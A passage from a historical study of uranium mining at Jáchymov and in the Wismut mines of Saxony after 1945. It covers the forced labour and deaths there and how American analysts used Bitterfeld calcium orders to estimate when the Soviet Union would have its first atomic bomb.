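Both agreements gave a great power a long, secret and exclusive claim on a small ally's ore. But the negotiations count against Zeman's suggestion. The Soviets first asked for half the mine, which the Trust never sought in the Congo. The treaty came to resemble the Belgian agreement largely because the Czechoslovaks insisted on owning the mine and selling its ore, and they probably had not seen the Belgian text. Two governments that wanted all of another country's uranium could easily have reached similar terms independently.

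The Soviet Union also got much closer control than the Trust had. The joint commission had two Czechoslovak and two Soviet members and needed the agreement of both sides, so Czechoslovakia formally had a veto. But one of the Soviet members would not let Czechoslovakia keep even the 10% of the ore it had been promised. The Soviet Union sent 107 experts to Jáchymov at the beginning of 1947, and they soon held many of the senior technical posts.

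Hakl considers the treaty a poor bargain for Czechoslovakia, because the only permitted buyer could dictate the price. Tomek thinks the terms were worse for the Soviet Union in the first few years. It paid for the mining and for the miners' housing and canteens, plus a percentage as profit, so the company had little reason to economise. The prices support Tomek's view. By the mines' own figures, a kilogram of uranium cost 7,199 crowns in 1946, or about $144 at the official rate of 50 crowns to the dollar, while uranium from the Congo had cost the Manhattan Project about $3.60 a kilogram. Another series in Tomek's table is much lower, probably because it uses the crowns introduced in the currency reform of 1953, but even at face value it makes Jáchymov's uranium seven times as expensive as the Congo's. The Soviet government was disregarding costs, as Groves had acknowledged it might. In 1949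 it negotiated the profit down to 15%.

### Masaryk's speech

Jan Masaryk, the foreign minister, nearly upset the arrangement two months after the signing. On 17 January 1946 he told the first session of the United Nations General Assembly, in London, that Jáchymov had given the world radium for medicine and that he hoped none of the uranium produced in Czechoslovakia would ever be used for mass destruction. The delegates applauded, and by Masaryk's account the Soviet delegation did so ostentatiously.

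The government in Prague was horrified. Fierlinger cabled the next day that he feared "very unpleasant political consequences". The Communist leader, Klement Gottwald, said the speech endangered relations with Moscow, and Stránský called it a terrible faux pas. They sent an official to tell the Soviet ambassador that Masaryk had not been speaking for the government. Masaryk offered to resign.

Masaryk knew about the treaty, but Jan Bělehrádek, a professor in the delegation who had drafted the passage on uranium, did not. Bělehrádek wanted to show that a small country could still speak for itself. The historian Karel Kaplan, whom Hakl follows, suggests that Masaryk believed he was within the rules because the cabinet had never approved the treaty's confidentiality clause. That may be right, but the speech did not reveal the treaty. Masaryk's offence was to express in public a hope that the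 treaty made almost impossible to fulfil.

A Reuters report that Masaryk favoured international inspection of uranium mines made matters worse. Hakl writes that a reporter had asked Masaryk whether he would support an inspection of Jáchymov, and he said yes. Masaryk told Prague that the reporter had built the story on a chance remark that the mines were under Czechoslovak control. He was by then in serious trouble, so his denial is weak evidence.

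### What the British and Americans found out

The Foreign Office had feared a Soviet-Czechoslovak uranium treaty since September 1945. On 4 January 1946 the British consul in Karlovy Vary went to Jáchymov and reported that a Russian garrison of about forty held the mines. The next day the Czechoslovak news agency announced that the Red Army had left and that mining would resume to produce radium for medicine. A month later the town's postmaster wrote to his party to dispute that the soldiers had gone. An informant later told the CIA that Czechoslovak troops had taken almost two months in 1946 to get the Russian guards out, and had finally used force of arms.

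In February a French diplomat told a British friend that Stalin had asked for Jáchymov's entire output. Three days after the treaty was signed, Prague had also asked the British to return 9.223 kilograms of "uran ore" that had ended up in Austria. British officials reasoned that it must be concentrate, because nobody weighs raw ore to the gram. A British expert calculated that it would contain only about a milligram of radium, which suggested that the Czechoslovaks and the Soviets wanted the uranium.

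Sir Charles Hambro, one of the Trust's first trustees, made what seems to have been the only attempt to get the ore. While in Prague on business for his family's bank in March 1946, he asked the authorities whether Czechoslovakia could export uranium. They told him that the ore would overburden the railways, that they would process it at home for radium, and that the Russians were interested but nobody was getting any. Hambro thought this was an excuse. The railway argument was weak, since that year's deliveries contained 18 tons of uranium. Even if the ore was only 2% uranium, that would have been 900 tons of rock, or a few trainloads over the year.

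By February 1947 American naval intelligence knew about the treaty, the security measures and the mining methods. The most detailed account is the CIA's *The Jachymov Uranium Mines*, which records what an informant with inside knowledge had learned up to the end of February 1948. The agency marked it as unevaluated. The informant described each mine and gave the output and grade of the ore at several. Rovnost, the best equipped, produced about 150 tons of ore a month, usually containing 2–7% uranium, which made it roughly 30 to 100 times as rich as Central Asian ore. Four of the mines for which the report gives both output and grade would together have produced between about 50 and 215 tons of uranium a year. The country actually delivered 103 tons in 1948, so an analyst who believed the informant would have been about right.

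The informant also described how workers prepared and shipped the ore. Women picked out the waste rock by hand, and workers then crushed, washed and dried the ore and sealed it in tins of about 30 litres. Until June 1947 one special train a month was enough to carry it. After that, Russian drivers also took some of it by lorry through Chemnitz, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

The CIA's released text says only that the ore went "reportedly to Russia". The Soviet plant that made uranium metal was at Elektrostal, near Moscow, but this account doesn't trace any shipment there. Someone at the mine could count trains without knowing which factory would receive the ore.

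### Prisoners of war and convicts

Jáchymov's managers had more trouble finding miners than finding uranium. Germans had done all the skilled work during the war, and Czechoslovakia was now expelling its German population. The Soviets offered some 53,000 of their own citizens, but the government in Prague refused to settle so many foreigners in the district. It accepted German prisoners of war from Soviet camps instead, and the first 250 arrived in March 1946. Zeman gives 7,966 employees in 1948, of whom 3,563 were prisoners of war. (Hakl's figures imply 3,663, so one of them has probably miscopied a digit.)

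The CIA's informant reported that half of the 1,500 prisoners who arrived in August 1947 had active tuberculosis. That autumn the managers began tying food to output. Prisoners had to produce 110% of the norm to get a full ration, and those who produced less than 90% got a miserable ration.

An international agreement required Czechoslovakia to stop using prisoners of war for forced labour in 1949. The Communist government, which had seized power in February 1948, replaced them with convicts. The first 209 reached Jáchymov in March 1949. The joint commission wanted 5,000 that year, then 5,500, then 6,400. A deputy minister of justice protested that the courts could not convict that many people by December. His minister, Alexej Čepička, ordered prisons to send convicts to the mines before their sentences were final, and warned senior judges that he would hold them responsible for any case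 still open on 30 June. In January 1950 Jáchymov had 3,980 convicts, 41.6% of them political prisoners.

The camps that many Czechs now associate with uranium contributed little to the first Soviet bomb. The first convicts arrived only five months before the bomb was tested. Paid workers and prisoners of war had mined nearly all the Czechoslovak uranium that could have gone into it.

### How much uranium Jáchymov supplied

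Tomek's table gives deliveries to the Soviet Union from all of Czechoslovakia. At first nearly all of this uranium came from in and around Jáchymov, but after 1948 a growing share came from newer mines. The employment figures come from Hakl.

| Year | Uranium delivered (tons) | Running total (tons) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 237 |
| 1946 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 909 |
| 1947 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 3,742 |
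| 1948 | 102.7 | 200.6 | 7,966 |
| 1949 | 147.2 | 347.8 | 13,653 |
| 1950 | 241.4 | 589.2 | 17,781 |

The first figure, 30.8 tons, is the least certain, because Tomek calls it ore in his text but lists it as metal in his table. If it was ore, it held perhaps a ton or two of uranium. Miners dug only 0.9 ton of the 30.8, and the rest came from stocks and old waste heaps, which explains why deliveries fell the next year. Hakl gives higher production figures for two of the years, 60 tons in 1947 and 281 in 1950.

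Output rose mainly because the managers added workers. Between 1946 and 1949 the workforce grew fifteenfold and deliveries eightfold. In October 1947 the Soviets asked for deliveries to triple the following year, but they only doubled. The Soviets had offered an interest-free loan, repayable in uranium, to cover most of the cost.

Tomek thinks that Jáchymov was vital to the Soviet Union in 1945 and 1946 because it allowed work on the bomb to start before anyone had found richer deposits. René goes further and calls it the only source in the Soviet bloc that miners could work at once, overlooking the mines in Central Asia. The quantities suggest a smaller role than either describes. By the end of 1946 Czechoslovakia had delivered at most 49 tons, about a fifth of the amount the Soviets had taken from Germany in barrels. Its deliveries did not reach 200 tons, enough to load the B Reactor, until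 the end of 1948. The Czechoslovak ore was a useful addition to the German stock but could not have replaced it in time for a first reactor.

Eastern Europe mattered more over a longer period. Brumme (2025) concludes in *Uranium Mining in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary and Poland 1945–1990* that mining in these countries conserved the Soviet Union's own deposits. Most of Czechoslovakia's share came from places that no one had listed as uranium sources in 1945. Příbram, south-west of Prague, eventually produced nearly six times as much uranium as Jáchymov.

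Jáchymov had lost its lead by 1947. The Soviet zone of Germany delivered three times as much uranium as Czechoslovakia that year, and five times as much in 1949. Zeman calls Jáchymov a decoy because its reputation drew attention to the side of the mountains with less uranium. About 420 people were working for the Czechoslovak company at Potůčky, on the border, where they could hear drilling and blasting from the mine at Johanngeorgenstadt, in Saxony. A CIA informant had heard that about 3,000 people worked at the Saxon mine.

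## The East German mines and the Wismut company

In 1945 geologists estimated that the Saxon side of the Ore Mountains, the range along the Czechoslovak border, held about 150 tons of uranium. By the end of 1990 the mines there and in neighbouring Thuringia had delivered 216,350 tons to the Soviet Union, according to *Glückauf at shaft 371*, a short history by Wismut, the company that ran them. That is more than 1,400 times the estimate. The estimate did not cover Thuringia, but Saxony alone had passed 150 tons before Wismut added its Thuringian mines in 1948.

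Soviet geologists had also greatly underestimated the district's uranium. They discovered their mistake before anyone else because the Red Army held the district and they could inspect the mines.

### Old silver workings

People had mined the Ore Mountains since the twelfth century, and silver made the district famous after 1470. Miners later dug cobalt and bismuth around the town of Schneeberg. Some of the same veins contained pitchblende. Silver miners had no use for it, so they left it in the rock or threw it on the waste heap.

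This made the district unusually quick to explore. A geologist with a radiation detector could walk over an old heap and learn whether the vein beneath it held uranium. If it did, he could take readings along the walls of the existing galleries without sinking a shaft. According to Wismut's published chronology, the Soviet authorities set up a unit to search for uranium at Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt on 14 September 1945, less than six weeks after Hiroshima. In January 1946 Soviet troops seized mines near Johanngeorgenstadt, and in April miners there and at Oberschlema brought up the first tons. The Soviet Council of Ministers did not formally decide to exploit the Saxon deposits until June.

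Getting from a search party to a working mine had taken seven months. In Central Asia the Soviet Union had to build roads to its deposits, but Saxony already had railways, towns and shafts. Loewe-Hannatzsch's (2020) study of the company's environmental record, *Umweltpolitik im Uranerzbergbau der SAG/SDAG Wismut in der DDR*, describes the area as one of the most densely populated in Europe.

At first workers sorted the ore by hand, and the best pieces went to the Soviet Union unprocessed. An informant quoted in the CIA's *Information on Uranium Mining in East Germany* (1950) said this ore travelled in ordinary box cars from Oberschlema station straight to Brest, on the Soviet border. Poorer ore went to mills in the district.

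Another CIA informant had worked at one of these mills, in the town of Aue, until February 1950, and he described how it extracted uranium. A ball mill ground the ore. In two of the three departments, workers leached it twice with 6–9% hydrochloric acid to dissolve the uranium, then added lime or lye to make the uranium settle out as a solid, which they pressed and dried. The third department dissolved the uranium with soda instead, which took about a week.

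The ore entering this mill contained only 0.01–0.018% uranium, about a fifth of the grade in Central Asia. It was presumably what remained after the sorters had taken the good pieces. The mill did not recover much of it either. One department treated 100 tons of ore a day, containing 10 to 18 kilograms of uranium. Its daily target was 235 kilograms of concentrate, if the CIA's translator guessed an unclear figure correctly, and the concentrate was 1.6–1.8% uranium. So the department recovered about

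235 × 0.017 = 4 kilograms

of uranium a day, and the rest went onto the dump or down the drain. The informant thought that the soda department extracted 97%, but his own figures for its ore and concentrate imply less than 30%.

According to the WISE Uranium Project, a campaign group's reference site, Wismut used small mechanical plants in the early years and moved to chemical treatment in the 1950s. The informant's account shows that chemical treatment had begun by 1949, though it was small in scale and did not work very well.

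### Output and workforce

Wismut's chronology puts uranium production in 1946 at 17.2 tons. *Wismut region, Germany*, from Nuclear Risks, another campaign site, gives 145 tons for 1947 and more than 1,000 for 1950. Output for 1949 can be estimated indirectly at about 735 tons, because the Soviet zone delivered five times as much as Czechoslovakia that year, and Czechoslovakia delivered 147.2 tons. If output grew by a constant percentage each year between 1947 and 1949, then output in 1948 was about 330 tons.

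| Year | Uranium (tons) | Running total (tons) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 17.2 | 17 | 10,000 (December) |
| 1947 | 145 | 162 | 46,000 (December) |
| 1948 | About 330 (interpolated) | About 490 | 100,000 (December) |
| 1949 | About 735 (from the Czechoslovak ratio) | About 1,230 | 137,000 (June) |
| 1950 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,200 | About 130,000 |

The employment figures up to 1949 come from East German labour offices, which did not always count people whom Wismut had hired directly. The 1950 figure comes from a German study of radiation disease, *Strahlenexpositionen und strahleninduzierte Berufskrankheiten im Uranbergbau am Beispiel Wismut* (2000). Wismut's chronology gives about 200,000 employees for 1950–51, which is hard to reconcile with either source. Turnover was so high that 200,000 may be roughly the number who worked for the company at some point in a year.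 West German publications of the early 1950s put the peak at 250,000 to 400,000, a range historians no longer accept.

Even on the lower figures, Wismut employed a very large number of people for the uranium it produced. In 1949 it produced about 5.4 kilograms of uranium per employee, while the Czechoslovak mines produced nearly 11. Part of the gap is due to Wismut counting construction crews and supply-factory workers among its employees. But the ore was also poorer than its later fame suggests, and the company used more labour to make up for this.

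Saxony's ore had no single grade that can be compared with the 0.07% of Central Asia or the 2–7% of Jáchymov's best mine. The veins contained lumps of rich pitchblende in a large amount of nearly barren rock. The average grade depended on how much of that rock a mining company counted as ore, and a pre-war company would have counted little of it.

### Reparations

Czechoslovakia had bargained over its uranium for three months and kept ownership of the mine, but Saxony was part of a defeated and occupied country, and the Soviet Union took its mines. It operated them for more than a year without settling who owned them. In May 1947, the Soviet military administration ordered the transfer of the Saxon mining companies to Soviet ownership as war reparations. The new owner entered the commercial register on 2 July as the Soviet State Joint Stock Company Wismut.

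*Wismut* is German for bismuth, a metal that miners had dug around Schneeberg since the fifteenth century, so the name was a plausible cover. Mikhail Maltsev, a general in the Soviet security service, directed the company. The Soviet Union ran some two hundred other companies in its zone through an office for Soviet property in Germany, but Loewe-Hannatzsch notes that Wismut took its orders directly from Moscow and that even the Soviet military administration had little say in it.

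The arrangement also let the Soviet Union largely disregard what the uranium cost, because the Germans were paying. One American estimate puts Wismut's spending in 1949 at 763 million marks. With an output of about 735 tons, a kilogram of uranium cost

763,000,000 ÷ 735,000 = about 1,040 marks,

or nearly $100 at the rate the Soviet Union used in its reparations accounts. That is some 27 times what the Manhattan Project had paid for uranium from the Congo. The Soviet Union credited Germany with 350 million marks of reparations for that year's uranium, less than half of what it had cost to produce. The estimate also leaves out housing, roads and compensation for land.

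Wismut had priority for scarce goods from the whole zone. When there were too few pumps or miners' lamps, the company took over or set up factories to make them, and other industries went short.

### Conscripts and volunteers

In 1946 the district had few skilled miners, and Wismut needed tens of thousands of workers. It could obtain them legally under Order No. 3 of the Allied Control Council, which governed all four occupation zones. The order, dated 17 January 1946, allowed labour offices to assign people to jobs for a fixed period. The western zones used the same power, especially for coal mines, but soon used it less. *A Gulag in the Erzgebirge?* (2015), an article on forced labour in the mines, reports that by mid-1947 the British zone's main industrial region, North Rhine-Westphalia, had 1,100 conscripted workers, while the Soviet zone still had 34,000.

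Labour offices in the Soviet zone abused this power most seriously that summer. If a man refused to sign on, the office could write in his record book that he was fit for mining and had declined to volunteer. He then had little hope of another job and lost his claim to the better ration cards and unemployment benefit. The Soviet secret police arrested doctors who found too many recruits unfit.

In June 1948 the zone's economic commission limited compulsory assignments to six months. Wismut evaded this limit by keeping workers' identity papers, which they needed to register a home or collect ration coupons. Some men ran away, and the police handcuffed those they caught and brought them back.

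By July 1948 conscripts made up 4.9% of the workforce in most industries of the Soviet zone, but 60% in the uranium mines. Before that autumn, Wismut had 50,000 to 70,000 registered workers, so probably 30,000 to 42,000 of them were conscripts. Nuclear Risks states that more than 40,000 people were forced to work there. This is reasonable as the number at one time in 1948, but probably too low as a total for the whole period, since so many people passed through the mines.

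Historians disagree about when compulsion ended. According to *A Gulag in the Erzgebirge?*, Juliane Schütterle thinks the rules of June 1948 largely ended conscription, whereas Rainer Karlsch, Zbynek Zeman and Ralf Engeln describe a shift to volunteers that year with indirect pressure continuing. The share of conscripts in July 1948 does not settle this, because men assigned in the spring would still have been serving their terms. The share fell sharply in 1949. The practice with identity papers supports the second view, since it could make a volunteer almost a conscript after he arrived.

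Many people did come willingly. Wismut offered food and clothing when many Germans were hungry, and Germans expelled from further east and returning prisoners of war often had nothing else. The CIA's informants reported that a miner could earn 500 to 1,240 marks a month, while a dispatcher at the same shaft earned 200 to 300. At the end of 1947, Jutta Knittel had been crocheting tablecloths for nine months when she saw in a newspaper that Wismut was looking for trainees. She became Germany's first woman mine surveyor.

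The towns did not have enough housing for so many people. Johanngeorgenstadt had 6,559 inhabitants in 1946 and about 32,870 a few years later. The authorities evicted families to house miners, and put other miners in inns, factories, barracks and tents. Until 1949 outsiders needed a special pass to enter the central mining districts.

### The dead and the sick

According to a Wismut health report cited in the ILO Encyclopaedia, an International Labour Organization reference work on occupational health, 1,281 miners died in accidents in the second half of 1949, and another 20,000 suffered injuries or other damage to their health. Many accounts repeat these numbers.

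The number of injured, about one worker in seven, is believable for mines full of untrained men with poor equipment and high quotas. The number of deaths is much harder to believe. It would mean seven deaths a day for six months, or nearly one in every hundred employees, counting those in offices and factories.

A former mine-safety official described a fatal accident at Object 1, the company's largest unit, with 54,000 employees. Early in December 1949, an overloaded electric cable caught fire in Shaft 31, the hoist stopped, and 41 men died in the smoke. He said General Maltsev would officially acknowledge only one death. The toll of 41 also needs some caution, because he testified in the West during the Cold War. Even so, a toll of 1,281 would require a fire that deadly every six days.

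Historians who read the East German files after 1990 found reports of fatal accidents, of Soviet foremen beating miners, and of men fleeing in large numbers. They also rejected comparisons between Wismut and Stalin's labour camps. But their work does not confirm the figure of 1,281, and they could not easily check it, because the Soviet side had removed the most important company records from before 1956. The report may have counted deaths from illness, or someone may have copied a figure for serious accidents as one for deaths. Until someone produces the original, the number should not be used as a count of miners killed in accidents. If Maltsev did hide deaths, however, the surviving official counts are too low.

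The diseases that came later killed more people and are far better documented. Until 1955 miners drilled dry, which filled the air with fine quartz dust, and the mines had no artificial ventilation to remove radon, the radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off. Specialists measure exposure to radon's decay products in working level months, each roughly a month's work in air at a standard concentration. The ILO Encyclopaedia estimates that miners received 30 to 300 working level months a year between 1946 and 1955, compared with 1 to 4 in the company's last years.

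Otten and Friedrich (2023), in *Uranerzbergbau Wismut*, count 14,533 recognised cases of silicosis, the lung disease caused by quartz dust, and 5,508 recognised cancers due to radiation between 1946 and 1990. The ILO Encyclopaedia's figures are within about 5% of these. The true totals are higher, because the company's insurers turned down some 1,700 lung cancer claims and German insurers accepted many more after 1990. Most of those who fell ill did so years after leaving the dustiest mines, so nobody could have counted them in 1949.

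Doctors identified the Schneeberg miners' disease as lung cancer in 1879, and Germany listed it as an occupational disease in 1925.

### What the West could have known

That disease was also a clue to what lay underground. In 1936 the biophysicist Boris Rajewsky had measured the radon in mines near Schneeberg and confirmed the suspected connection with lung cancer. The spa at Oberschlema sold baths in radioactive water. Miners had produced small amounts of uranium in the district since the middle of the nineteenth century, and in 1908 the Saxon government had declared all finds of radioactive material state property. All this was public, and Jáchymov was in the same mountains, a short distance across the border.

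None of this showed how much uranium there was. Water and air can pick up radon from uranium spread too thinly to mine, and the old workings exposed only the upper part of the veins, which Wismut eventually followed to a depth of 2,000 metres. A careful geologist in London or New York who had read everything in print could have estimated that there was little uranium, but he should still have concluded that Saxony was worth watching.

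Even the low estimate for Saxony met Groves's own standard of 100 tons, so Saxony should have been on his list. But his letter of December 1945 left out the Soviet zone of Germany, where the search for uranium had been under way for almost three months.

American troops occupied Thuringia and part of Saxony from April 1945 until the beginning of July, when they withdrew to the zone boundaries agreed in 1944. On 26 June an American team at Weida, in Thuringia, forced German officials to hand over the country's radium reserve of 21.8 grams, more than the Tiuia-Muiun mine had yielded in thirteen years. Weida is about 13 kilometres from Ronneburg, which later became one of Wismut's main mining centres.

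Some German writers have thought the Americans too foolish to notice the uranium they were giving up. Others have argued that people who took such trouble over the radium and the physicists must have known about the deposits in general terms. They may have, but they could have known about the radium in a laboratory's safe without knowing anything about the ore in the ground nearby. Either way, Washington was not going to break the agreement on the zones for a deposit thought to hold 150 tons.

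The mines did not stay secret for long once Wismut began conscripting people from all over the zone. West German newspapers were reporting on them by the autumn of 1947. In March 1948 a West Berlin paper, *Der Sozialdemokrat*, printed a young man's letter telling his father he had been conscripted into "a living grave". The accompanying article pointed out that the uranium mines were in the Ore Mountains, not in the Urals. American occupation officials were collecting testimony from people who had been at the mines, some of it through the mail censorship office. The West German Social Democrats ran their own network of informants in the east, whose reports described the Soviet companies there as a state within the state.

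From late 1947, Western newspaper readers could know that the Soviet Union had a very large uranium mine in Saxony, but its output was difficult to learn. Refugees could describe the food, the accidents and the size of the crowd at the shaft, though even the last was hard to judge. An informant on the Czechoslovak side had heard of 3,000 people at the Saxon mine, when Wismut as a whole employed about 46,000. Some West German estimates were several times the true figure.

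Better-placed witnesses did not necessarily help. The man from the mill at Aue could give the strength of the acid and the names of the foremen, but by his figures all three departments produced a total of about 8 kilograms of uranium a day. That is between two and three tons a year, less than half a percent of Wismut's output in 1949. An analyst who took the mill as typical would have greatly underestimated Wismut's output, because most of the uranium must have left the district in richer ore or through other plants.

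The trains were a better guide to output. The CIA's informant reported that three or four of them left Oberschlema with the best grade of ore in October 1949, each with about 40 cars holding 15 to 20 tons apiece. That is between 1,800 and 3,200 tons of ore, which would contain 18 to 32 tons of uranium at a grade of 1%, or 90 to 160 tons at 5%. An analyst needed the assay results to choose between these estimates. Wismut weighed and tested its processed ore at a plant called Zeche 50, where only Soviet soldiers worked in the first years.

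## Calcium from Bitterfeld and the American estimates

Without the assays from Zeche 50, analysts in Washington could not tell how much uranium was leaving Saxony. From December 1946, however, they could estimate the Soviet supply from orders for calcium. A factory needs calcium or magnesium to turn uranium compounds into metal, and the Soviets were ordering very pure calcium from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in their zone of Germany. They ordered much more than they could have used if they had been as short of uranium as the Americans believed. The analysts reported this contradiction but still trusted the ore figures.

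### Thirty tons a month

The first report came from a chemical engineer at the plant, which had belonged to the German company I. G. Farben. He told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had just begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, and that lorries took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He thought calcium slowed something down in the making of atomic explosives. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section knew it was for making uranium metal. They had read investigators' reports on the Auer works at Oranienburg, which had used calcium to make Germany's uranium metal during the war. Intercepted letters had also shown them that Nikolaus Riehl's team from Auer was still together in the Soviet Union.

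By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the story. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, about twice the amount the engineer had reported. Distilling calcium, by evaporating it in a vacuum and condensing the vapor on a cooled surface, leaves many of the impurities behind.

The Americans and the British both checked whether so much calcium might have an ordinary use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure metal, which radio tube makers used to remove traces of gas, and another 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The amount the Soviets wanted was therefore not much greater than the plant's wartime output, but no German industry had ever needed calcium pure enough to require distilling. The Soviet specifications also allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, a limit that matters for a reactor but not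 for radio tubes, because both elements absorb neutrons.

American manufacturers made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses, about a hundredth of what the Soviets wanted. Steury gives this figure as total American production, but the total must have been higher, because Union Carbide was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.

### How much uranium the calcium could make

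The analysts took their chemistry from Frank Spedding, who ran the atomic research institute at Ames, Iowa. He told them that reducing uranium oxide with calcium always gave poor metal. They had seen this for themselves in uranium cubes captured from the German project, which were full of oxides and holes. Uranium fluoride worked much better, because the whole charge melted properly and the uranium came out sound. The reaction is:

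UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Each uranium atom weighs about 238 units and requires two calcium atoms of 40 units each, so a ton of calcium can produce at most

238 ÷ (2 × 40) = about 3 tons of uranium.

The analysts assumed instead that each ton of calcium would yield about 2 tons of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium a month meant 60 tons of uranium. A factory has to use more calcium than the equation requires to reduce all the fluoride, and it loses some material at every step. Early in 1948 the Americans took the Bitterfeld data to Union Carbide, whose engineers judged the likely efficiencies from their own experience. By mid-1949 the analysts were estimating 1,500 tons of uranium from 680 tons of distilled calcium, a ratio of 2.2, or about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. This ratio was reasonable and, if anything, cautious. A higher one would have made the conflict with the ore figures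 worse.

At 60 tons of uranium a month, the Soviets could have filled a reactor like the B Reactor in less than four months. But that rate assumes the 30 tons of calcium a month that they had ordered, and Bitterfeld delivered less. Steury writes as though the plant was already shipping that much in January 1947, yet by the end of the year it had distilled only about 112 tons, about half of it satisfactorily pure. If the Soviets could have used all 112 tons, they could have made about 220 tons of uranium, roughly one reactor load.

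### The factory at Elektrostal

Lowenhaupt's section also needed to know where the calcium was going, but sources named half a dozen places. One British report put some deported Bitterfeld scientists at "Sverdlov near Gorki". Eric Welsh, the head of British atomic intelligence, dismissed it because there was no such town. Years later Lowenhaupt looked the name up and found that Sverdlov was an explosives factory near Gorky.

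The best evidence pointed to Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had flown there for a job interview, reported that Riehl was producing uranium on an industrial scale. In 1946, according to Lowenhaupt, the British learned that a ten-ton wagon of ore was leaving the Jáchymov district for Elektrostal every ten days. At a grade of 5%, those 365 tons of ore a year would contain about 18 tons of uranium, which matches the recorded Czechoslovak deliveries for 1946. Then a source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied a document showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. A laboratory would not need ore and calcium by the wagonload, so the Americans concluded that Elektrostal had a full-scale uranium factory.

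Welsh soon had an agent at Bitterfeld who supplied monthly shipping lists, itemized by box. In Lowenhaupt's opinion, by 1948 the British knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Soviets did. They knew much less about what happened to the calcium after it crossed the Soviet border.

### The estimates from 1946 to 1949

The Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA the following year, made the first American estimate of the Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946, before the news from Bitterfeld arrived. The estimate was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons, and the group's analysts called their long-range forecasts "at best educated guesswork". The table gives their forecast for the bomb and the main ones that followed.

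| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1948 (British) | Not known | January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors | Mid-1953 |
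| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The calcium first affected the estimates in June 1947, when the analysts inferred from the orders that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two Hanford reactors. But they wrote that Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. By their count, the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

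The 514 tons of oxide contained about 437 tons of uranium. This was a good estimate, since the German stock, the Czechoslovak and Saxon deliveries up to mid-1947 and the Soviet mines' output in 1946 add up to roughly 440 to 460 tons. The 437 tons were enough to load two Hanford-type reactors, at 200 tons each. If the reactors then used 500 tons a year between them, the reserves would have lasted more than four years. So on the analysts' own figures, the Soviets could have run both reactors for years and made dozens of bombs before they ran out of ore.

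The date does not appear to depend on ore either. The analysts thought the Soviets had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first operated in December 1942. They wrote that, in the worst case, the Soviets would now progress as fast as the Manhattan Project had. The United States took about 31 months to get from its pilot reactor to its first test in July 1945, and 31 months from 1 June 1947 is 1 January 1950, the limit the analysts gave.

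This method would have given a close estimate with the right starting date. The first Soviet pilot reactor began operating in Moscow on 25 December 1946. The American interval between first reactor and first bomb test, counted in days from 2 December 1942 to 16 July 1945, would have put the Soviet test on 8 August 1949, three weeks before it took place.

The Bitterfeld files contained a clue to the earlier date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the plant a set of purity limits that they had simply calculated from how strongly each impurity absorbs neutrons. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic ones. At the time, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues thought the Soviets had made measurements on a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction. He later realised that the Soviets could set the new limits because they now had a working reactor.

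In December 1947 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told leading members of Congress that the Soviets almost certainly could not produce a bomb before 1951, a more pessimistic view of Soviet progress than the agency had held before. Seven months later, in Hillenkoetter (1948), *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, he told Truman that a bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 but most probable in mid-1953. He had also learned that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority", presumably Stalin, was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This was true enough but misleading, because Stalin's anger could also speed up the project.

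The same memorandum acknowledged that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The analysts had since talked to more geologists, read more of the literature and received some information from the field. They therefore raised their estimate of the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to a maximum of 20 bombs if the first was completed in 1953, or 50 if it was completed in 1950. Both figures imply about ten bombs a year. At 15 to 30 tons of uranium a bomb, that would take 150 to 300 tons a year, roughly what one Hanford-type reactor would use.

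Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer, forecasting in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951, about sixteen months too late. Steury says that the committee based this mainly on the limited supply of "weapons-grade uranium". If he means ore, the British did base their date on a shortage of uranium. But the term normally means uranium enriched in uranium-235, in which case the committee may have been thinking of the plants that separate isotopes.

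### The first bomb and the later stockpile

By mid-1949 the analysts had two estimates of how much uranium metal the Soviet Union could have made. The table compares each estimate with the 200 tons needed to fill the B Reactor and shows how many bombs the uranium could eventually supply, at 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton.

| Basis of estimate | Uranium metal (tons) | Loads for the B Reactor | Bombs |
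|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled calcium | 1,500 | 7.5 | 50–100 |
| Ore, possible | 1,320 | 6.6 | 44–88 |
| Ore, probable | 850 | 4.3 | 28–57 |

The calcium figure of 680 tons is less certain than it looks. Bitterfeld stopped distilling for about a year from 1 July 1948, and would have made only 570 tons by then even if it had met its full target of 30 tons a month from December 1946. The rest was probably calcium that the analysts thought the Soviets were distilling in the USSR, at a plant they had inferred from the stoppage. The three estimates also differ less than later criticism suggests, and any of the estimated amounts would have been more than enough for a first bomb.

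The ore figures did lower the number of reactors the analysts expected. The calcium suggested two, but in the 1949 estimate they settled on one, either a Hanford-type reactor or one that used heavy water. This happened to be closer to the truth, because the first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, as the CIA learned in 1956. One reactor would make roughly half as much plutonium as two, but it could still make enough for a test.

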